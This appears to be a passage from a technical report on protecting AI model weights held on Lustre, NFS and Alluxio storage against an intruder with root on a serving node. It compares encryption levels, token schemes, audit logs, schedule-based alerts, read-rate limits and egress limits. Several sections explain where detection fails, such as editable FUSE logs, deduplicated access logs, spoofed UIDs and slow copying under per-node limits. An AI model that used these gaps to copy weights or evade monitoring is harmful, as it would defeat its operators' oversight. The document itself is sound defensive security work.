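Proving identity adds little overhead, but checking or encrypting all the data can slow reading severely. Lustre lets the administrator choose a level of protection for each type of connection. Its weakest Kerberos level, `krb5n`, authenticates without encrypting anything. The stronger levels are `krb5a`, which protects message headers, `krb5i`, which protects whole messages and file contents against changes, and `krb5p`, which encrypts them. Shared keys have similar levels.

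The oldest measurement below comes from a 2018 message by Mark Roper to the Lustre mailing list. He tested encryption with shared keys on five small Amazon virtual machines.

| Test | Protection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Degremont, one client | Authentication only | No loss on large reads and writes. File-management operations 5% slower on average, and directory lookups 23% |
| Degremont and Dauchy, two clients | Kerberos at various levels | Most file-management operations 4–10% slower, file deletion up to 25% |
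| Degremont and Dauchy, up to 64 clients | Kerberos with data checksums or encryption | Up to 85% less bandwidth than with authentication only |
| Traill, Cambridge-1 | Encryption | 30–70% lower throughput |
| Roper, five clients | Shared-key encryption | Reads 81% slower, writes 53% slower |

Loading weights means opening a few files and reading a lot of data, so authentication alone should add almost nothing to start-up time. With `krb5n`, one NVIDIA machine still reached 91 GiB/s. Encryption can slow loading much more. If it cuts bandwidth by 85%, an 800 GB model that normally loads in three minutes takes 20. This is close to the worst case, but it explains why NVIDIA decided against anything beyond `krb5n` for the storage servers.

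The operator can use stronger protection on connections to the metadata servers, where messages are small, and only authentication on connections that carry file contents. The weights then cross the network unencrypted, so someone who can record the traffic while nodes load the weights can copy them. On Cambridge-1, encryption was off for the fast InfiniBand network, and the network's own rules blocked client machines from communicating with each other.

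These losses come partly from encrypting data on general-purpose processors, and Degremont and Dauchy thought better algorithms might reduce them. For NFS, Myklebust and Lever considered hardware acceleration more likely for TLS than for Kerberos because many other network services use TLS. No hardware for Kerberos encryption had reached the market at the time.

### Cloud tokens for Lustre

Google's GSSIAM scheme would connect Lustre to cloud identity systems like the one EFS uses. In *Managed Lustre*, Wang argues that Kerberos is too slow because it encrypts every packet. The `krb5p` mode does, but `krb5n` does not, and NVIDIA lost no bandwidth using it. A stronger argument for GSSIAM is that cloud customers already manage their machines' identities in a cloud identity system, so they could avoid running a KDC.

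When a node mounts Lustre, a program on the node fetches a token from the identity service. The node sends the token and its account name to the first metadata server, which has an outside service validate them. The server then creates a temporary client group for that account and subdirectory, and sends the node a session handle, which the node uses to connect to the other servers.

The servers also tie the session to one of the project IDs that Lustre attaches to files for quotas. If a file has a different project ID, they refuse access whatever UID the client sends. Suppose model A's files have project ID 101 and model B's have 102. Root on a node with a session for project 101 can't read model B's weights, even by switching to the UID that owns them.

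This would improve on AUTH_SYS, because the server makes the decision and the client can't choose the project ID. Wang says it solves the risk from "local root", but root on the node can still read every file in project 101. Root can also use any other session open on the node, or run the program that fetches tokens and request more.

The access an intruder gains with root therefore depends on which tokens the identity service will issue to that node. If model A's nodes can get tokens only for project 101, the intruder gets only model A. If one cloud account serves the whole fleet and can get a token for each of the ten projects, the intruder can mount them all. Giving all the weights one project ID would expose them all with a single token. This is tempting when several teams use one base model, because each file and each session can have only one project ID.

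After the mount, GSSIAM neither signs nor encrypts requests. The server associates the verified identity with the connection and treats every request that arrives on it as coming from that identity. This avoids the overhead of checking every message, but an attacker who could insert requests into another node's connection might read that node's model without a token. Wang describes no cryptographic check that would stop this, so the network still has to prevent nodes from sending traffic under each other's addresses.

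Withdrawing access may also take time, because only the first metadata server checks with the identity service. It does so at intervals, and the other servers copy its decisions later. Wang gives no figure for the delay. At 6.4 GB/s, an intruder could copy 384 GB during each minute of it.

Google is developing GSSIAM, with reviewers from DDN and The Lustre Collective. Wang projected it for version 2.18. No one seems to have published a test of GSSIAM against an intruder with root access. Such a test should include requests sent directly to the storage servers.

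## Encryption, read logs and rate limits once a client is admitted

Once a node has proved its identity, the file server can't distinguish the operator's software from an intruder with root on that node. The operator can still withhold the keys to encrypted files, watch for reads that don't fit the node's work, and slow down copying. Of these measures, only encryption keeps the weights unreadable, and it works only if the model's key never reaches the compromised node.

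### Where the data becomes readable

Disk encryption on the file server protects the weights if someone steals a drive. But a running server decrypts each file before sending it to an admitted node, and encryption in transit ends at that node, so neither protects the weights from an intruder there.

Lustre can also encrypt individual directories on the client, using a Linux kernel library called fscrypt, so the servers hold only encrypted contents. Full support arrived in version 2.15, according to *Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2023).

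| Encryption | Stolen drive | Eavesdropper on the network | Attacker who takes over the file server | Root on an admitted node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server disks | Protected | Can read | Can read | Can read |
| In transit | Can read | Protected | Can read | Can read |
| Per directory, on the client | Protected | Protected | Gets encrypted contents | Can read only directories whose keys are on the node |

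Each encrypted directory tree has a master key. When a client creates a file there, it generates a random 16-byte number and combines it with the master key to derive a key for that file. The random number is stored with the file, while the master key stays on the clients.

In the example fleet, each model would have its own directory and master key, and model A's nodes would hold only model A's key. Root on gpu-node-17 could still mount the whole share and take any UID, but could not read the other nine models. In Ihara's test, root on a third node likewise failed to open an encrypted file.

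### What root sees with and without the key

| | Key on the node | No key on the node |
|---|---|---|
| File names | Readable | Encoded |
| Owner, permissions and timestamps | Visible | Visible |
| File size | Exact | Rounded up slightly |
| Contents | Readable | Encrypted |
| Deleting files | Possible if permissions allow | Possible if permissions allow |

Once the key is on a node, root can copy everything the key protects. The Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)* concludes that "usually fscrypt provides no meaningful protection in this scenario". The exception is data whose key is absent from the node throughout the attack. If an intruder stays on a node while it switches from model A to model B, both models' keys are exposed. Other users on the node can also read the decrypted files unless file permissions block them, so those permissions are still needed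 between containers.

Without the key, the node's kernel won't open the files. Root could modify the kernel to fetch the raw data, but Buisson sees no risk to confidentiality because the data is useless without the key. Encryption therefore still protects the files if the node fakes its address or gets around its fileset, whereas the controls in the previous sections depend on the server rejecting the request. Encryption also keeps the contents secret from an attacker who copies the files from a compromised file server, although fscrypt doesn't guarantee this if the attacker alters files before an authorised node opens them.

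### Handling the keys

The scheduler could install a model's key just before loading and remove it afterwards, as with a short-lived Kerberos ticket. *Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2024) includes among its design goals denying access once the key leaves memory and working with a batch scheduler. Removal is incomplete, however, because the kernel keeps the keys of files that are still open, can't erase copies of a key that other programs hold, and frees decrypted data without wiping it. The software should therefore close the weights files and erase its own copy of the key before the scheduler removes the key.

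Removing the key from a node protects the models it served earlier, provided the intruder arrived after the key and the decrypted data were gone. It doesn't protect the model the node is serving now. An intruder who was there during the load could have copied the key, which opens every file in the directory, so the operator should give each new version of a model its own directory and key. The service that hands out keys needs the same checks as one that issues Kerberos tickets.

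Buisson found that encryption reduced read speed by less than 10%, which would add at most 20 seconds to a three-minute load. His test used one client on a network that carries about 12 GB/s, so the loss could be larger on faster machines. Buisson's 2020 documentation says that encrypted files don't support direct I/O, a way of reading that skips the kernel's cache. This may slow loaders that rely on it.

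To encrypt existing weights, an operator has to copy them into a new encrypted directory, and the old data may remain recoverable from the disks. In 2023, Buisson was still developing a way to back up encrypted files without their keys. A backup machine that reads the files as a normal client needs all ten keys, which makes it more valuable to an intruder than any serving node.

The kernel documentation lists CephFS, but not NFS, among the filesystems that support fscrypt. An NFS server could use fscrypt on its own disks, but it would decrypt the weights before sending them. To get the same protection on NFS, the operator would have to encrypt the files before storing them and use a loader that can decrypt them.

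### What Lustre records

Lustre's metadata servers keep a changelog, which administrators can use as an audit log. According to the Lustre operations manual, each changelog entry contains the time, the file's FID, the user's UID and GID, and the client's NID. This is enough to identify which node opened which model, but the changelog omits file opens by default. To record them, the administrator has to enable that entry type and register a changelog user.

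According to the manual, logging file opens can reduce performance because the server must write an entry for each one. Loading a model opens only a few large files, so the slowdown should be small on a share that holds mostly weights.

The log has several weaknesses:

- It records opens but not how much data the client then read.
- Root can choose the UID that appears in the entry, so the NID is more useful, provided the network prevents nodes from faking addresses.
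- Lustre records an open only once per UID and GID while that user has the file open in the same mode. If the rule applies across nodes, an intruder using model B's UID might leave no entry while a real model B node is loading.
- Administrators can turn off auditing for a group of clients. The manual suggests this for backup machines, to keep them from flooding the log, but those machines may be able to read every model.

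Lustre can also record denied opens, by default at most once a minute for each user and file. A process serving model A has no normal reason to open model B, so even one denied attempt deserves attention.

Two other features count activity instead of listing opens. According to The Lustre Collective, Lustre 2.17 adds statistics for each nodemap, so an operator can see how much a group of clients reads, but not which client in the group did the reading. Jobstats, which is off by default, counts operations and bytes for each job. But the client supplies the job's identifier, so root on the client can attribute its reads to another job.

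### What Alluxio records

The enterprise edition of Alluxio logs management operations by default but not data reads. Once the administrator turns on data logging, the level of detail depends on the interface. The table is based on the sample records and descriptions in Alluxio's *Audit Log*.

| Interface | User in the sample | Client address in the sample | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Name, group and role | Yes | Every call, with the size of the response |
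| Hadoop | Name, group and role | Yes, but unreliable if the machine has several network cards | Opens and other file operations |
| FUSE | "anonymous" | None | Opens and closes |
| Python library | "anonymous" | Yes | Downloads and other file operations |

vLLM would normally use FUSE, which has the least informative log. A record shows that someone opened model B but not who or from where. If each node's FUSE process writes its own log, the operator can identify the node by where the log came from, but root on that node can edit it. The software should send entries to another machine as soon as it writes them, which by default is every five seconds. Alluxio's guide is also inconsistent about FUSE, because the text rules out entries for individual reads but a sample contains one.

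The workers can keep a separate access log, which Alluxio's *Audit and Access Logs* describes as a deduplicated record of loads, cached and uncached reads, and deletions. Root on a client can't edit a log on another machine. But the newer version of Alluxio's *Audit Log* recommends refreshing the deduplication filter only every 100 minutes. If the filter ignores which client made the request, an intruder's read could go unrecorded because a legitimate node had recently read the same file.

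According to Alluxio, the master in its open-source edition can log the username, address and path for each file metadata operation. The client supplies the username, so the address is again better evidence.

### Why volume alone is a poor signal

At 10 GB/s, reading a 1 TB model takes 100 seconds, whether a node is starting normally or an intruder is copying the files. Copying would also be hard to detect from the fleet's total reads, since Fireworks AI's cache delivers about 2 PB a day and all 8 TB of the example fleet's weights would add only 0.4% to that.

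A daily read limit for each node would catch an intruder who takes everything at once, because a node that serves one model doesn't need to read ten. It could easily miss the theft of one extra model, because a node that crashes and restarts reads its own model twice, which is about the same amount of data. An intruder could also stay under the limit by spreading the copying over several days.

### Comparing reads with the schedule

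A better signal is a node opening a model that it wasn't scheduled to serve. Finding these cases requires joining two sets of records:

1. The file server reports the time, the client's NID and the FID of each weights file that a client opens.
2. The monitoring software converts the NID to a node name and the FID to a model, using a table that the operator updates with every new model.
3. It looks up which model the scheduler had assigned to that node at that time.
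4. It raises an alert if the two models differ or the node had no assignment.

| Time | Node | Model opened | Model assigned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:01 | gpu-node-17 | A | A since 12:00 | Normal start |
| 12:40 | gpu-node-17 | B | A | Alert |
| 15:10 | gpu-node-17 | A | A, with no restart | Worth checking |
| 18:02 | gpu-node-17 | B | B since 18:00 | Normal switch |
| 18:30 | gpu-node-340 | C | None | Alert |

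This monitoring doesn't depend on how much data is read, so reading slowly doesn't help the intruder. The operator has to allow for clock differences and legitimate exceptions such as benchmarking. The monitoring software must run outside the serving nodes. An intruder who controls the scheduler can still create an assignment that matches the theft.

Comparing reads with the schedule also fails to detect an intruder who copies only what the node is supposed to load. This comparison is most useful where the storage rules are broad, such as on the reserve nodes that can read every model. If a node can read only the models assigned to it, the server should refuse any other read, so an alert would mean that the restriction had failed.

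Some tools already link schedulers to storage or react to particular reads. Jobstats groups file operations by the scheduler's job number. Slides from the Lustre User Group (2017) describe how Slurm, a scheduler common in research computing, can reserve storage bandwidth for each job. WEKA's *Audit and forwarding management* describes how that cluster filesystem can send its audit records to an outside system that acts on operations in chosen directories. To detect theft, an operator would still have to add a check that the model a node opened is the one it was assigned.

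### Bans and limits on reading

When an alert arrives, the operator can ban the client, which Lustre 2.17 supports for each nodemap. A mistaken ban does little harm if the node has finished loading, because it no longer needs the share. Bans could therefore be automatic if tests confirm that they don't disturb the running model. But network rules must stop the intruder from returning under another address, and an intruder copying at 10 GB/s could take 300 GB during a 30-second delay before the ban.

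The operator could instead slow reads in advance. By default, Lustre's servers process requests in the order they arrive, but administrators can switch to a token bucket filter. Each class of requests then has a bucket that gains tokens at a fixed rate. The server uses one token for each request, and when the bucket is empty, further requests wait.

The Lustre Wiki's *Lustre NRS Configuration* gives an example that limits one client to 100 requests per second. If each request carries 1 MB, that is about 100 MB/s. But the limit applies separately on each storage server, so a client reading a file spread over eight servers could get 800 MB/s.

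*A Configurable Rule-Based Classful Token Bucket Filter Network Request Scheduler* (2017) presents the filter as a way to stop one application from flooding the filesystem, and Aguilar (2025) proposes it for limiting users who overload a system. The storage servers enforce the rules, so root on a client can't turn them off. But rules can select requests by UID, GID or job, all of which root can change, so a security limit should use the client's address instead.

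The Lustre Collective's planned improvements include a rate-limit filter that applies to a whole nodemap, with sample limits of 10 to 30 GB/s per tenant. This would protect poorly against theft. If fifty nodes share a limit of 10 GB/s and each loads 1 TB, they need about 83 minutes, but an intruder who reads while the other nodes are idle can copy 1 TB in 100 seconds. Another planned feature would help an intruder even more by letting tenants exceed their limits when the servers are idle.

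Limiting each node's read rate separately also slows legitimate startups. At 100 MB/s, an attacker needs 2.8 hours to steal 1 TB of weights, but a new node needs just as long to load them, which is far too slow for a traffic spike.

The operator could avoid this by allowing full speed during a scheduled load and lowering the limit afterwards. At 10 MB/s, copying another 1 TB model would take 28 hours. The scheduler would have to raise the limit before every restart, and if that step failed, a crashed node would stay out of service for a day. Banning loaded nodes from the share until their next start would be stricter and take about the same amount of work.

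### Limits on data leaving the cluster

Limiting traffic leaving the cluster can slow the theft of weights without slowing model startup, because serving nodes need to read terabytes quickly but don't need to send that much data out.

| Where the limit applies | Speed | Time to copy 1 TB | Effect on serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share to node | 10 GB/s | 100 seconds | None |
| Share to node | 100 MB/s | 2.8 hours | Starts take hours |
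| Cluster to outside | 1 Gbit/s | 8,000 seconds (2.2 hours) | Probably none for text |
| Cluster to outside | 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | Little room for a large fleet |

Suppose a node produces 5,000 tokens of text per second, at about four bytes each. That is 20 KB/s, and sending 1 TB at that speed would take about 580 days. All 500 nodes together would send 10 MB/s, enough for 1 TB in 28 hours. The operator should limit each node as well as the whole site, so that one compromised node can't use capacity meant for the rest. Real limits would need to be higher to allow for busy periods, and much higher for services that produce images or video.

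An outbound limit also makes the schedule comparison more useful, because it gives the operator time to act on an alert. At 1 Gbit/s, a terabyte takes more than two hours to leave the cluster. Unlike per-directory encryption, the limit also covers the model that the compromised node is serving. But it works only if every route out has a limit. A company that copies weights between data centres needs a faster connection to do so, and serving nodes shouldn't be able to use it.

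Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected to lower the limits over time until stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It also found that introducing the controls forced it to learn what data was leaving its internal systems. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) lists the controls alongside a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. The announcement gives no speeds, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

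Thiergart and colleagues propose enforcing the limit in hardware and setting it according to the model's size, so that it holds even if nobody detects the attack. They also suggest reducing legitimate traffic by removing a model's reasoning text before its answers leave the protected area. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes compressing the answers, since text usually compresses better than weights. In its strictest design, the most capable model sends only a few bits at a time to a weaker model, which writes the full answer for the user.
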